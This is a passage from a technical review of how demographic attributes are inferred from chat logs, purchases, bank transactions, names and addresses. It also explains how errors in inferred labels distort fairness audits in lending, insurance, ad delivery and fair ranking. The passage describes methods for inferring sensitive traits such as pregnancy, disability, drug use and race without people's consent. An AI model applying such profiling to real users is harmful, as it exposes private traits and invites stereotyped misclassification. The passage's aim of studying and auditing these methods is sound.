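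*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Garimella removed every message that a filter flagged as directly stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then prompted Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, to predict each user's gender, age band and country.

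The guesses were scored by weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each group, weighted by group size. For gender, the language model scored 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a conventional classifier and 0.52 for always guessing "man". For age, it scored 0.51, only slightly above the conventional classifier's 0.48.

Error rates differed widely between groups, which the averages don't show. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled roughly 240 people as women, when there were 360. It correctly identified only 53% of the Pakistani users. When it predicted a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom 91% of the time.

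Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found that it relied on stereotypes. It associated questions about programming or finance with men, and an interest in current technology with youth. These errors can hide the disparities an audit is meant to detect. For example, a chatbot might give worse answers to women who ask about programming. The model would classify many of those women as men, and the users it labelled as women would mostly be those who ask about other things.

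### Language models that read purchases

Language models have so far done poorly at predicting income from purchases. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) gave small models up to 50 Amazon transactions per customer. The best model's predictions were off by an average of 1.63 income brackets out of six. If customers were spread evenly over the brackets, always guessing the third would be off by an average of 1.5. The researchers included the task as an illustration and say it doesn't suit language models especially well.

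*From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) describes a system that a Japanese bank already uses to profile tens of millions of customers with a language model. Running the model once for every customer would cost too much, so the bank runs it on about 50,000 common transaction patterns, each consisting of the other party's name and whether the money went in or out. For each pattern, the model describes the kinds of people it suggests and estimates how many of the people with that pattern fit each description. A customer's profile combines the descriptions attached to their transactions.

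For example, a payment to a company that offers babysitting, housekeeping and elderly care suggests a busy parent in a two-income household, with an estimate of about 0.45. A payment from the same company suggests that the customer works there. The bank's fixed categories cover attributes such as occupation, retirement and having children, and the model adds free-text descriptions.

More than 99.9% of customers have at least one transaction that matches a pattern, but this measures coverage, not accuracy. Customers average only about five transactions in six months, so many profiles must be based on very little data. By the model's estimate, the busy parent description is wrong for more than half of the people who make that payment.

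Mitsuhashi and colleagues couldn't publish the bank's data, so they measured accuracy on the same public Amazon records that the classifiers in the table above used. The method predicted gender fairly well, with an average F1 of 0.79 across women and men. For ten other attributes, the mean AUC was 0.61:

| Attribute | AUC |
|---|---|
| Became pregnant | 0.78 |
| Had a child | 0.74 |
| Uses a wheelchair | 0.71 |
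| Diabetes | 0.62 |
| Uses marijuana | 0.58 |
| Divorced | 0.57 |
| Drinks alcohol | 0.55 |
| Smokes cigarettes | 0.53 |
| Moved home | 0.52 |
| Lost a job | 0.52 |

The method works best for events and conditions that lead people to buy particular things. Its results for job loss and divorce are indistinguishable from guessing. A language model that read each customer's full history did no better on average, so profiling patterns instead of reading everything isn't the main problem.

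The support vector machine had an AUC of 0.73 for smoking, compared with 0.53 here, but the two approaches performed equally well on diabetes. The results aren't directly comparable because the two evaluations used different sets of users, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues counted people who had recently stopped smoking as smokers. Still, the smoking results suggest that a modest number of real labels can be more useful than a language model's general knowledge.

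Some companies act on such predictions. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began applying a restricted version of ChatGPT to every user under 18 it can detect. To judge such a system, an outsider would need to know what fraction of users under 18 it misses, what fraction of adults it restricts by mistake, and what fraction of all users are under 18. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of users are under 18 and that the system flags 90% of them and 10% of adults. Half of the people it restricts would then be adults, even though its overall accuracy would be 90%.

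### Whose labels the model learns from

Every model in this section was trained or tested on people who agreed to reveal something about themselves, but an auditor wants to use it on people who didn't. In Bhagat and colleagues' setup, for example, the recommender is trained on users who share their gender and predicts it for users who keep it private. If the two groups behave differently, a test on held-out volunteers will overstate how well the model works on the private users, and the auditor won't be able to tell by how much.

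Classifiers may be less accurate for users who haven't given their gender than for those who have. On Last.fm, users who left their gender blank were less active than those who gave it, so a model would have less data on the people it needs to classify. The Amazon classifiers were trained only on users who had bought at least 50 different products, and half of those users had bought from 142 or more categories. Customers who have bought from five or six categories would be much harder to classify, which matters if the shop is worried about how it treats light buyers.

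Having few labels may be less of an obstacle than who provides them. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, predicted gender from the films a recommender suggested to each user. On MovieLens, their best accuracy was 76.1% when 10% of users supplied labels and 76.4% when 90% did. On a smaller set of Last.fm listeners, it rose from 57% to 65%. The MovieLens figure is only about four points better than always guessing "man", so the extra labels may have made little difference because the suggested films held little more information about gender.

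Models also go out of date. The Amazon purchases cover 2018 to 2022, and the researchers divided people at random, so they trained and tested the model on the same five years. Their test doesn't show how well the model would do on purchases from 2026. The bank's system has a related weakness, because it saves computing time by reusing the descriptions it has already attached to a pattern. If people without diabetes started wearing glucose monitors, the system would keep marking them as diabetic until somebody updated the old description.

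Moving a model to another service raises similar problems. Even if the classifier in the race example kept the same error rates at a shop where 30% of customers are Black, its precision would rise from 20% to 55%. The error rates would probably change too, since the same purchase can mean different things in different places. A language model can read any kind of log, but its accuracy varies from one log to another.

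Zaman and Garimella compared four logs from the same 212 people in India. ChatGPT histories gave the best predictions of age and education, with weighted F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.78. YouTube searches were best for religion, at 0.83, and Google searches were best for income, at 0.62. Scores for gender were between 0.86 and 0.90 on all four logs, but 174 of the 212 people were men, and always guessing "man" would have scored 0.74.

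They ran the language model afresh on each log, so their results don't show whether a classifier trained on one service works on another. If the shop used a classifier trained on Amazon's customers, it would have to test the classifier on a random sample of its own customers and count the errors for women and men separately.

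## How errors in group labels change a measured disparity

When the online shop compares recommendations for predicted women and predicted men, some of the labels will be wrong. These errors are often related to how well the recommender serves a customer, and the measured gap can then be too small, too large or even in the wrong direction. If the errors were unrelated to quality, they would only shrink the gap, as mixing does in behavioural groups, and the shop would know that the true gap was at least as large as the measured one.

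Much of the research on this problem concerns American lending, where firms and regulators look for racial gaps without knowing most borrowers' race. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) derived the error for two ways of measuring a gap from predicted labels.

### Two ways to use a predicted probability

Let A be a person's true group, which is either a (the advantaged group) or b (the disadvantaged group). Let Y be the outcome, which is 1 if the person gets a loan and 0 if not. The true disparity is

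δ = μ(a) − μ(b)

where μ(u) is the average of Y among the true members of group u. The auditor doesn't know A but has some proxy information Z, such as an address, and a model that turns it into a probability of belonging to each group, P(A = u | Z). Chen and colleagues assume that these probabilities match the true shares, so the errors they describe remain even with unlimited data.

The thresholded estimator assigns a person to group a if P(A = a | Z) is above a cut-off q of at least 0.5, assigns them to group b if P(A = b | Z) is above q, and drops everyone else. It then subtracts one group's average outcome from the other's.

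The weighted estimator keeps everyone and counts each person partly in both groups:

μ_W(u) = Σ_i P(A_i = u | Z_i) Y_i / Σ_i P(A_i = u | Z_i)

The estimated disparity is μ_W(a) − μ_W(b), the difference between the two groups' weighted averages. Someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group a counts as 0.7 of a person in group a's average and 0.3 in group b's.

### Two lenders in a divided city

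Chen and colleagues illustrate the estimators with a city that has one rich and one poor neighbourhood. The rich one has 70 loan applicants from group a and 30 from group b, and the poor one has 30 from group a and 70 from group b. The auditor knows only where each applicant lives.

Suppose a lender looks only at income. It approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one.

- **True gap:** group a's approval rate is (70 × 1 + 30 × 0) / 100 = 70%, and group b's is (30 × 1 + 70 × 0) / 100 = 30%. The gap is 40 points.
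- **Thresholded gap, with a cut-off of 0.5:** everyone in the rich neighbourhood counts as group a and everyone in the poor one as group b. The rates are 100% and 0%, so the gap is 100 points.
- **Weighted gap:** each rich applicant counts as 0.7 of a person in group a, and each poor applicant as 0.3. Group a's rate is (100 × 0.7 × 1 + 100 × 0.3 × 0) / 100 = 70%. Group b's is (100 × 0.3 × 1 + 100 × 0.7 × 0) / 100 = 30%. The gap is 40 points, which is correct.

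Thresholding fails here because it wrongly puts the 30 successful members of group b in group a and the 30 unsuccessful members of group a in group b, and both errors widen the measured gap.

Suppose another lender practises affirmative action. It approves 70% of group a and 80% of group b in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of group a and 30% of group b in the poor neighbourhood.

- **True gap:** group a's rate is (70 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.2) / 100 = 55%, and group b's is (30 × 0.8 + 70 × 0.3) / 100 = 45%. The gap is 10 points.
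- **Thresholded gap:** the rich neighbourhood's rate is (49 + 24) / 100 = 73%, and the poor one's is (6 + 21) / 100 = 27%. The gap is 46 points.
- **Weighted gap:** group a's rate is 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2%, and group b's is 0.3 × 73 + 0.7 × 27 = 40.8%. The gap is 18.4 points.

This time both estimators overstate the disparity. Weighting does so because it counts 70% of the 73 successful applicants in the rich neighbourhood as group a, when only 49 of them (67%) belong to it.

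### When weighting is right

Chen and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the error in each group's weighted average approaches

μ_W(u) − μ(u) = − E[Cov(1(A = u), Y | Z)] / P(A = u)

Here 1(A = u) equals 1 for members of group u and 0 for everyone else, and P(A = u) is the group's share of the population. The numerator is the covariance between membership and outcome among people with the same proxy information, averaged over everyone. In a neighbourhood where a share p of applicants belong to group a, the covariance for that group is p(1 − p) times the difference between group a's average outcome and group b's.

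For the affirmative-action lender, the covariance in each neighbourhood is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10), or −0.021. Dividing by group a's share of 0.5 and reversing the sign gives an error of +4.2 points for group a. Group b's error is −4.2 points, so the weighted gap is 8.4 points too large.

The error is zero if the two groups have the same average outcome among people with the same proxy information, as they do with the income-only lender. The groups can still have different average outcomes overall, as they do with this lender, where the true gap is 40 points.

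Weighting understates the gap if the advantaged group does better even among people with the same proxy information. For example, suppose a third lender ignores income and approves 70% of group a and 30% of group b in both neighbourhoods. The true gap is again 40 points, but weighting gives 6.4 and thresholding gives 16. When approval depends only on group membership, as it does here, the weighted gap equals the true gap multiplied by the squared correlation between the predicted probability and true membership. That correlation is 0.4 in this city, so the weighted gap is 0.4² × 40 = 6.4 points.

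### Two sources of error in thresholding

Chen and colleagues trace the error of the thresholded estimator to two kinds of difference. One is between members of different groups who live in the same sort of place, and the other is between members of the same group who live in different places. Their formula simplifies to this rule for a group's average:

error = (share of the labelled group who don't belong) × (their average − the average of correctly labelled members) + (share of true members who don't get the label) × (the average of correctly labelled members − their average)

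With the affirmative-action lender, 30% of the people labelled a belong to b, and their approval rate is 10 points higher than that of the correctly labelled members of a. This adds 3 points to group a's estimated approval rate. The label also excludes the 30% of group a who live in the poor neighbourhood, where the group's approval rate is 50 points lower, which adds another 15 points. Together, these errors raise the estimate from the true 55% to 73%.

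Missed members usually matter more when the cut-off is high, because it leaves out so many people. The people who remain live where their group is most concentrated, and in a segregated country they may be much richer or poorer than other members of that group. Raising the cut-off to make each label more certain can therefore make the estimate of the gap worse.

### A test on 17 million mortgage applications

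American mortgage lenders must report applicants' race, so researchers can check both estimators against the reported data. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012. The public data omit surnames, so they used the racial composition of each applicant's census tract as the predicted probability. In one Alabama tract, 86% of adults were white, 10% were Black, 2% were Hispanic and 1% were Asian or Pacific Islander. Everyone in that tract counts as white with a cut-off of 0.8 but is left out of the audit with a cut-off of 0.9.

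Thresholding estimated the white approval rate approximately correctly but underestimated the Black and Hispanic rates, so it overstated both groups' gaps with white applicants, while weighting understated those gaps. The error from thresholding tended to grow as the cut-off rose, and raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of unlabelled applicants from 6.5% to 63%.

The thresholded error arose for a similar reason to the one in the city example. The Black and Hispanic applicants whom the cut-off labelled correctly were the ones who lived where their own group predominated, and they were less likely to get a loan than those who lived elsewhere. Weighting had the opposite error because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

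The error was smaller at a cut-off of 0.5 because two opposing errors partly cancelled. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that 0.5 is the best cut-off, because the errors might not cancel in other data. An auditor without true labels cannot find out which cut-off is best. For the gap between white applicants and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could overstate or understate the gap, while weighting understated it only slightly.

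The test included only applicants who reported their race, and adding surnames would have made the prediction more accurate. But it shows that two reasonable methods can give different estimates, one above the true disparity and the other below it, even with millions of records.

### Predicting race from surname and address

Regulators and lenders usually combine neighbourhood with surname, using the BISG method. It calculates the probability that someone with surname s in area g belongs to race r:

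P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ_r′ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r, and P(g | r) is the share of members of race r who live in that area. The denominator is the sum of P(r | s) × P(g | r) over all races, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

*Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, America's consumer finance regulator, applied this method. According to the census, 73% of people named Smith are white. Suppose for simplicity that the rest are Black. The odds that a Smith is Black are then 27 to 73. If a Smith lives in an area whose share of the country's Black adults is ten times its share of the country's white adults, the odds rise to 270 to 73, a probability of about 79%.

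The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States, and tend to have higher incomes.

The CFPB tested its predictions on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. The AUC for identifying Black applicants was 0.95, and the correlation between the predicted probability and reported race was 0.70. Even with probabilities this accurate, if an outcome depended only on whether someone was Black, a weighted estimate of the gap would be only about half its true size, because the square of 0.70 is 0.49.

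A cut-off of 0.8 labelled 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, and 7,230 of those labels were correct. Because 11,073 applicants had reported that they were Hispanic, the label missed 35% of them, and 13% of the people who received it weren't Hispanic. How much these errors would distort a measured gap depends on how the people missed and the people wrongly included fared with lenders.

### The dispute over car loans

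Predicted race became a political issue because of a case against Ally, one of the largest American car lenders. Ally set a minimum interest rate for each customer based on risk, let the car dealer add a markup, and shared the extra revenue with the dealer. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice concluded that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher markups than similar white borrowers since April 2011. They ordered Ally to pay $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties.

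American car lenders generally can't ask customers their race, so the case relied on BISG. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2015) criticized the method, citing internal memos showing that it could identify only about 19 of every 100 African-American applicants in a dataset with known race. CFPB officials also acknowledged in other internal documents that BISG might overestimate disparities, according to Auto Dealer Today's *CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology, American Banker Reports* (2015).

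The car-finance industry had already commissioned its own study. In *Fair Lending*, Baines and Courchane (2014) examined 8.2 million car-loan contracts and argued that errors in predicted race probably led regulators to overstate disparities and the harm to consumers. They also argued that legitimate business factors, together with corrections for these errors, largely explained the differences in markups. The industry had an interest in this conclusion, though it may still be correct.

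The figure of 19 in 100 does not by itself show that the CFPB's measured gaps were too large. Counting a person as "identified" requires some rule, such as a cut-off, but the CFPB said that it used the probabilities directly in its analyses. It also warned that cut-offs can make measured gaps too small. Even when a method misses many Black borrowers, the effect on the measured gap depends on whether those borrowers paid more or less than the ones it identifies.

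For the same reason, the thresholding error that Chen and colleagues found in mortgages can't simply be read across to the Ally case. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, note that the CFPB's 2014 paper didn't explain how it turned probabilities into disparities. Another researcher assumed that it put them into a linear regression, which estimates how much the outcome changes as the probability of belonging to a group rises from 0 to 1. Regression can give a very different answer from weighting, as the lenders in the divided city show:

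| What the lender does | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at income | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Favours group b at each income level | 10 | 46 | 18.4 | 115 |
| Looks only at group membership | 40 | 16 | 6.4 | 40 |

The regression measures the gap correctly when the lender's decisions depend only on group membership. When neighbourhood affects the outcome directly, the regression counts differences between neighbourhoods as racial differences and can produce impossible gaps of more than 100 percentage points. Fisher and colleagues describe another researcher's simulation in which regression recovered the gap when a fee depended on race but was materially biased when the fee depended on neighbourhood income.

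The dispute is partly about why markups varied. If dealers in mostly Black areas charged all their customers more, a regression would exaggerate the racial gap. If dealers charged Black customers more than white customers from the same area, a regression could be about right, and weighting would understate the gap. Reliably telling these explanations apart would require knowing the true race of at least some borrowers.

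Later research has not settled the argument. An article from the Chicago Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, reports disparities in car loans, based on CFPB data and predictions of borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. It identifies racial animus among dealers as the likely reason Black borrowers paid higher interest rates. This supports the CFPB's broader claim but isn't an independent check on the predictions, because the article relies on the same kind of prediction.

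Researchers with better information about race have found that estimates based on BISG can be too small or too large. In North Carolina, where voters report their race, McCartan and colleagues compared the shares of Black and white voters registered as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 points, but the most popular method of estimating it from BISG gave 24.1. Fisher and colleagues cite a study of small-business loans in which weighting with BISG gave a gap of 1.4 points, while predicting race from images gave 2.3. Studies of mortgages, however, have found that regressions with BISG tend to overestimate racial gaps.

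The legal basis for cases like Ally's has also weakened. In 2018, Congress disapproved the CFPB's guidance on car lending. According to the CFPB's *Ally Financial Inc. and Ally Bank* page, rules issued in April 2026 reject liability for disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a policy that doesn't explicitly treat that group differently.

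### When errors widen a gap instead of diluting it

Car insurance is a clear example of the two effects working against each other. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, with the average premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postcode. They predicted each voter's race from first name, surname and address, and assigned each voter to the most likely group.

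They then calculated how much more each group paid than white voters, using reported race and then predicted race. To isolate dilution, they also replaced each person's premium with the average for their true group and compared the predicted groups. The differences are in dollars a month:

| Group | Reported race | Dilution alone | Predicted race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
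| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Using predicted race made the premium gap between Black and white voters look 29% too large, even though dilution alone would have shrunk it by about a third. This happened because the predictions were more likely to label someone Black if they lived in a mostly Black area, and premiums also varied by area. For Hispanic and Asian voters, this effect was too weak to offset the dilution, so their measured gaps were too small.

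Even after Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and the postcode's income, poverty and unemployment, the measured gap between Black and white voters still differed between the two sets of labels. It was $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by predicted race.

The premiums in this study differ only by postcode, age and gender, so two people who share all three have the same premium whatever their race. This makes the study much like the case of the income-only lender, where thresholding exaggerates the gap. Real insurance prices also depend on credit and driving records, and the errors might differ if the data included them. Even so, the study is good evidence that an auditor can't assume misclassification makes a measured gap understate the true one.

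### Using the outcome to predict the group

Weighting mismeasures the disparity because it gives successful and unsuccessful applicants from the same neighbourhood the same probability of belonging to a group. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) address this in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* by adding the outcome, which they call context, to the predictors of race.

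The affirmative-action lender shows why using the outcome to predict group membership can help. In the rich neighbourhood, 49 of the 73 successful applicants and 21 of the 27 unsuccessful ones belong to group a. A model that uses the outcome therefore gives them a 67% and 78% probability of belonging to group a, respectively, instead of 70% for everyone in the neighbourhood. In the poor neighbourhood, 6 of the 27 successful applicants belong to group a. Adding up the probabilities for successful applicants in both neighbourhoods gives 49 + 6 = 55 successful members of group a out of 100, which is the true rate.

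Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested the idea on 1.46 million mortgage applications from five eastern states. They trained models on 70% of the applications, using approval, reason for refusal, income, loan amount and predictions from census tracts. On the remaining 30%, the models estimated approval rates more accurately than ordinary weighting for all four racial groups studied. Ordinary weighting was especially inaccurate for Black and Hispanic applicants.

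In a second test, they used party membership to help predict race in a sample of about 200,000 North Carolina voters, with half of the voters used for training. Their estimates of each party's racial composition were nearly perfect, while the standard methods' estimates were consistently off in the same directions.

The mortgage comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from observing the outcome, because the new models also had other financial information and were trained on about a million applicants whose race was known, while the ordinary predictions used only census data. The method needs demographic labels for some people in the setting being audited, which the shop lacks unless it runs a survey. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest that a small amount of such data can help, though neither of their training sets was small. If the share of women among well-served customers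 has changed since the survey, the corrected probabilities will be wrong again.

### Label errors in recommender audits

In a recommender audit, activity can have the same role as neighbourhood in lending, because it affects both the predicted label and the quality of recommendations. The formulas work with any numerical outcome, so Y can be a yes-or-no decision or a customer's NDCG@10 score.

In the earlier example of 500 women and 500 men, men score 10 points higher on average, although women are more active. If the shop predicts gender from activity alone, active customers might have an 80% chance of being women and inactive customers a 20% chance. Even if these probabilities are exactly right, both estimators wrongly show women scoring higher than men. The gap is 2 points with thresholding, which labels all active customers as women and all inactive customers as men, and 1.2 points with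 weighting.

A good classifier would use what people buy as well as how much, and would make smaller errors. The direction of those errors depends on why recommendation quality differs between men and women. The table below assumes that men get better recommendations overall, that active users get better ones than inactive users, and that the classifier gives correct probabilities. It also assumes that the classifier treats high activity as a sign of whichever gender is more active, and that the cut-off is 0.5, so nearly everyone gets a label.

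| Who is more active | Quality for women and men with the same proxy information | Weighted gap | Thresholded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Equal | Correct | Too large |
| Men | Better for women | Too large | Too large |
| Men | Better for men | Too small | Could be either |
| Women | Better for men | Too small or reversed | Too small or reversed |
| Neither | Better for men by the same amount at every activity level | Too small | Too small |

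If the less active customers get better recommendations, as Ji and Zhang found on several datasets, activity shifts the thresholded estimate in the opposite direction. The shop would need to know some customers' gender to tell which row of the table applies.

Weighting can measure a disparity correctly for some questions about a recommender. Chen and colleagues point out that the error disappears if the proxy includes everything that determines the outcome. Suppose the shop wants to know whether it recommends more expensive products to men. If the recommender uses only the purchase log, and the shop predicts gender from that same log, a woman and a man with identical logs see identical products. The weighted gap in average recommended price will then be correct, as long as the predicted gender probabilities are accurate.

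The same reasoning doesn't work for NDCG@10, which also depends on what customers bought in the hidden part of their history. A woman and a man with identical logs get the same ten recommendations, but the man may be more likely to buy one of them. Weighting would miss part of that difference, which may be what the audit is meant to find.

A proxy that leaves out activity can also add error to the weighted estimate. The Amazon classifiers described earlier used whether a customer had bought from a category but not how often. Women and men with the same recorded categories could therefore differ in activity, and so in the quality of their recommendations. Including the number of purchases would remove this source of error, even if it hardly improved the accuracy of the gender predictions.

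Activity can distort an audit even if women and men are equally active, because light buyers are harder to classify. Imagine 1,000 women and 1,000 men, half of each group heavy buyers and half light. The classifier gives every heavy buyer a 95% or 5% chance of being a man, and every light buyer a 60% or 40% chance. Among heavy buyers, men score 0.40 and women 0.36. Among light buyers, men score 0.30 and women 0.20. These are the gaps that the shop would find:

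| Method | Gap between men and women, in points |
|---|---|
| True labels | 7.0 |
| Thresholded, cut-off 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Thresholded, cut-off 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Weighted | 1.8 |

A cut-off of 0.8 excludes every light buyer, the group in which women fare worst. A cut-off of 0.5 includes light buyers, but 40% of their gender labels are wrong. Weighting performs worst here because the gap is largest among the customers whose gender is least certain. If the shop uses a cut-off, it should report what share of light and heavy buyers are excluded, which it can count without knowing anyone's gender.

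## Audits and fair rankings that relied on inferred attributes

Once the online shop has predicted its customers' genders, it can use the labels only to measure a gap, or also to change what individual customers see. If the shop only measures, labelling a woman as a man slightly distorts the averages for both groups. If it also improves recommendations for predicted women, she misses the improvement, and a man labelled as a woman gets it. Researchers and companies have used inferred labels in both ways, mostly for race and gender in advertising, recruitment and holiday bookings.

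### Testing ads in pairs

To check whether Facebook shows a job ad to fewer Black users than white users, an auditor could buy an ad, target equal numbers of both groups and compare how many in each group see it. An unequal audience wouldn't prove that Facebook's algorithm is biased. One group might spend more time online that day, or other advertisers might be bidding more to reach it, which makes it more expensive to reach.

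Auditors therefore run two ads at the same time, aimed at the same people. They might pair an ad for hip-hop with one for music in general, or an ad for a job mostly done by men with one for a job mostly done by women. Competition and browsing habits affect both ads equally, so any difference between the two audiences must come from how the algorithm treats the ads. An early audit of this kind found that Facebook delivered job and housing ads unevenly by race and gender even when the advertiser targeted all groups equally.

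Platforms don't report the race of the people who saw an ad, so the auditor has to choose an audience whose race is already known. Most audits have used voter lists, but only a few American states record race on them. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) studies what happens if the auditor instead uses BISG to predict race from names and addresses.

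One study applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters with a cut-off of 0.5 and compared the labels with the voters' recorded race. Of the people labelled Black, only half were Black, while 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of the people labelled white, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups.

The researchers then simulated ads so they could set how biased the platform was. Everyone has the same chance R of seeing the neutral ad. For the biased ad, a Black user's chance is R × S and everyone else's is R × (2 − S), so S = 1 means no bias. The auditor measures skew, which is the Black share of the neutral ad's audience minus the Black share of the biased ad's audience.

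Take an audience of 30,000 people, half labelled Black and half labelled white, with R at 6.5% and S at 0.87. The formulas in the paper give these results:

| | True race | BISG labels | BISG labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share, neutral ad | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.1% |
| Black share, biased ad | 43.5% | 47.8% | 27.6% |
| Skew, in points | 6.5 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Test statistic (significant above 1.64) | 4.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |

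With true race, the auditor easily detects the bias. With BISG labels, the measured skew is about a third of its true size, and the auditor would conclude that there was no significant evidence of bias. For a small bias, the formulas simplify to

measured skew ≈ true skew × (1 − p − q)

where p is the share of people labelled Black who aren't, and q is the share of people labelled white who are Black. Here that is 1 − 0.50 − 0.14, or about 0.35.

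In this model, label errors can hide skew but can't create or exaggerate it. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had expected errors in both directions. The result depends on the assumption that two people of the same race are equally likely to see the ad, however they are labelled. In the insurance and mortgage data described earlier, where the labels depended on people's addresses, errors exaggerated some gaps. If a platform showed a job ad less often in mostly Black areas, label errors could exaggerate the skew here too.

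The researchers defend the assumption by noting that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses detailed summaries of each user's behaviour, not BISG, to decide who sees an ad. But those summaries may well reflect where people live, so auditors shouldn't assume that errors always make the skew look smaller.

### Correcting the audit for wrong labels

The platform reports only totals, so an auditor can't correct individual labels. In the example, the totals for the biased ad are 976 viewers labelled Black and 1,065 labelled white. Both totals depend on R and S, which the auditor doesn't know, and on the error rates, which come from voter records. The auditor can use the two totals to solve for R and S, and then estimate how many viewers really belong to each group.

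In the example, the correction moves 521 of the viewers labelled Black to the white group and drops 33 who belong to neither. It moves 122 of those labelled white to the Black group and drops 35. That leaves an estimated 544 Black and 1,429 white viewers. The auditor does the same for the neutral ad and repeats the test. The corrected skew is still below 6.5 points because this audience is actually only a third Black, so the same bias changes the Black share by less.

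The researchers tried this at many levels of bias. With an audience of 10,000, about 650 people saw each ad, and the uncorrected audit missed bias when S was between about 0.74 and 0.92. At those levels, a white user is between 17% and 70% more likely than a Black user to see the ad. The corrected audit detected bias throughout that range. The range shrank with audiences of 30,000 and 60,000, and when the researchers raised the cut-off to 0.7 or 0.9, although a higher cut-off leaves out people whose names say little about their race.

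The correction probably makes the test find bias too often. In the example, it more than doubles the measured skew, and it magnifies chance variation in who saw the ad by a similar factor. The test doesn't account for this extra variation because it treats the estimated totals as if the auditor had counted them. By a rough calculation, it would wrongly find bias in a fifth to a quarter of audits of an unbiased platform with this audience, when the rate should be 5%.

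The method therefore seems better suited to estimating the size of a skew than to deciding whether one exists, which requires a larger audience. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann acknowledge that they didn't account for uncertainty in the error rates, and they tested the correction only on simulated ads.

### Re-ranking people by predicted group

A fair ranking algorithm takes a ranked list, for example of job candidates, and reorders it so that each group gets a suitable share of the top places. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested how one such algorithm, DetConstSort, behaves when the group labels are wrong. LinkedIn developed DetConstSort for its recruitment search. For every k, the top k places must include at least p × k members of each group, rounded down, where p is the group's share of all candidates. If women are 40% of the candidates,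 the top ten must include at least four women and the top 20 at least eight. Within these limits, the algorithm ranks candidates with better scores as high as it can.

The researchers judged each list partly by how evenly it divided readers' attention between groups, since people look mainly at the top of a list. They assumed that the first result gets 1.5% of a reader's attention and that each later result gets slightly less than the one before. They divided the average attention for the group that got the least by the average for the group that got the most, so a score of 1 means equal attention. They also checked how closely the mix of groups at each point in the list matched the mix in the population.

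The first simulations covered six populations with three or four racial groups and varied the accuracy of the labels. Before re-ranking, the attention score ranged from 0.60 to 0.91 across the populations. Fairness improved steadily as the labels became more accurate, but with poor labels, some re-ranked lists were less fair than the original ones. Accuracies went as low as 10%, which is unrealistic, since random labels would be right a third of the time with three equal groups. The simulations therefore show that re-ranking can reduce fairness, but not how often it would in practice.

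For a more realistic test, the researchers collected real rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 American startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes, whose gender was known. Three crowd workers judged each person's race from a photograph, and the researchers accepted the majority view. They compared re-ranking based on these labels with re-ranking based on the output of five inference algorithms. Three predicted race from names, one predicted gender from first names, and one predicted both from faces. The algorithms often labelled members of minorities as white, and the face-based one often labelled women as men.

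For chess players, re-ranking with inferred labels was much less fair than re-ranking with the better labels. One combination of algorithms produced a less fair list than no re-ranking. For equestrians, the results were closer to the fair ranking. The founders' list was already reasonably balanced, so re-ranking could improve it less.

The errors also harmed particular groups. In the chess data, one algorithm labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, and labelled three Hispanic men as white. DetConstSort then gave places meant for Hispanic men to other people, and actual Hispanic men got a smaller share of the top places than before. Some algorithms also labelled high-ranking Asian men as women. DetConstSort therefore overcounted the women near the top and promoted actual women less, so they received less attention than in the original ranking.

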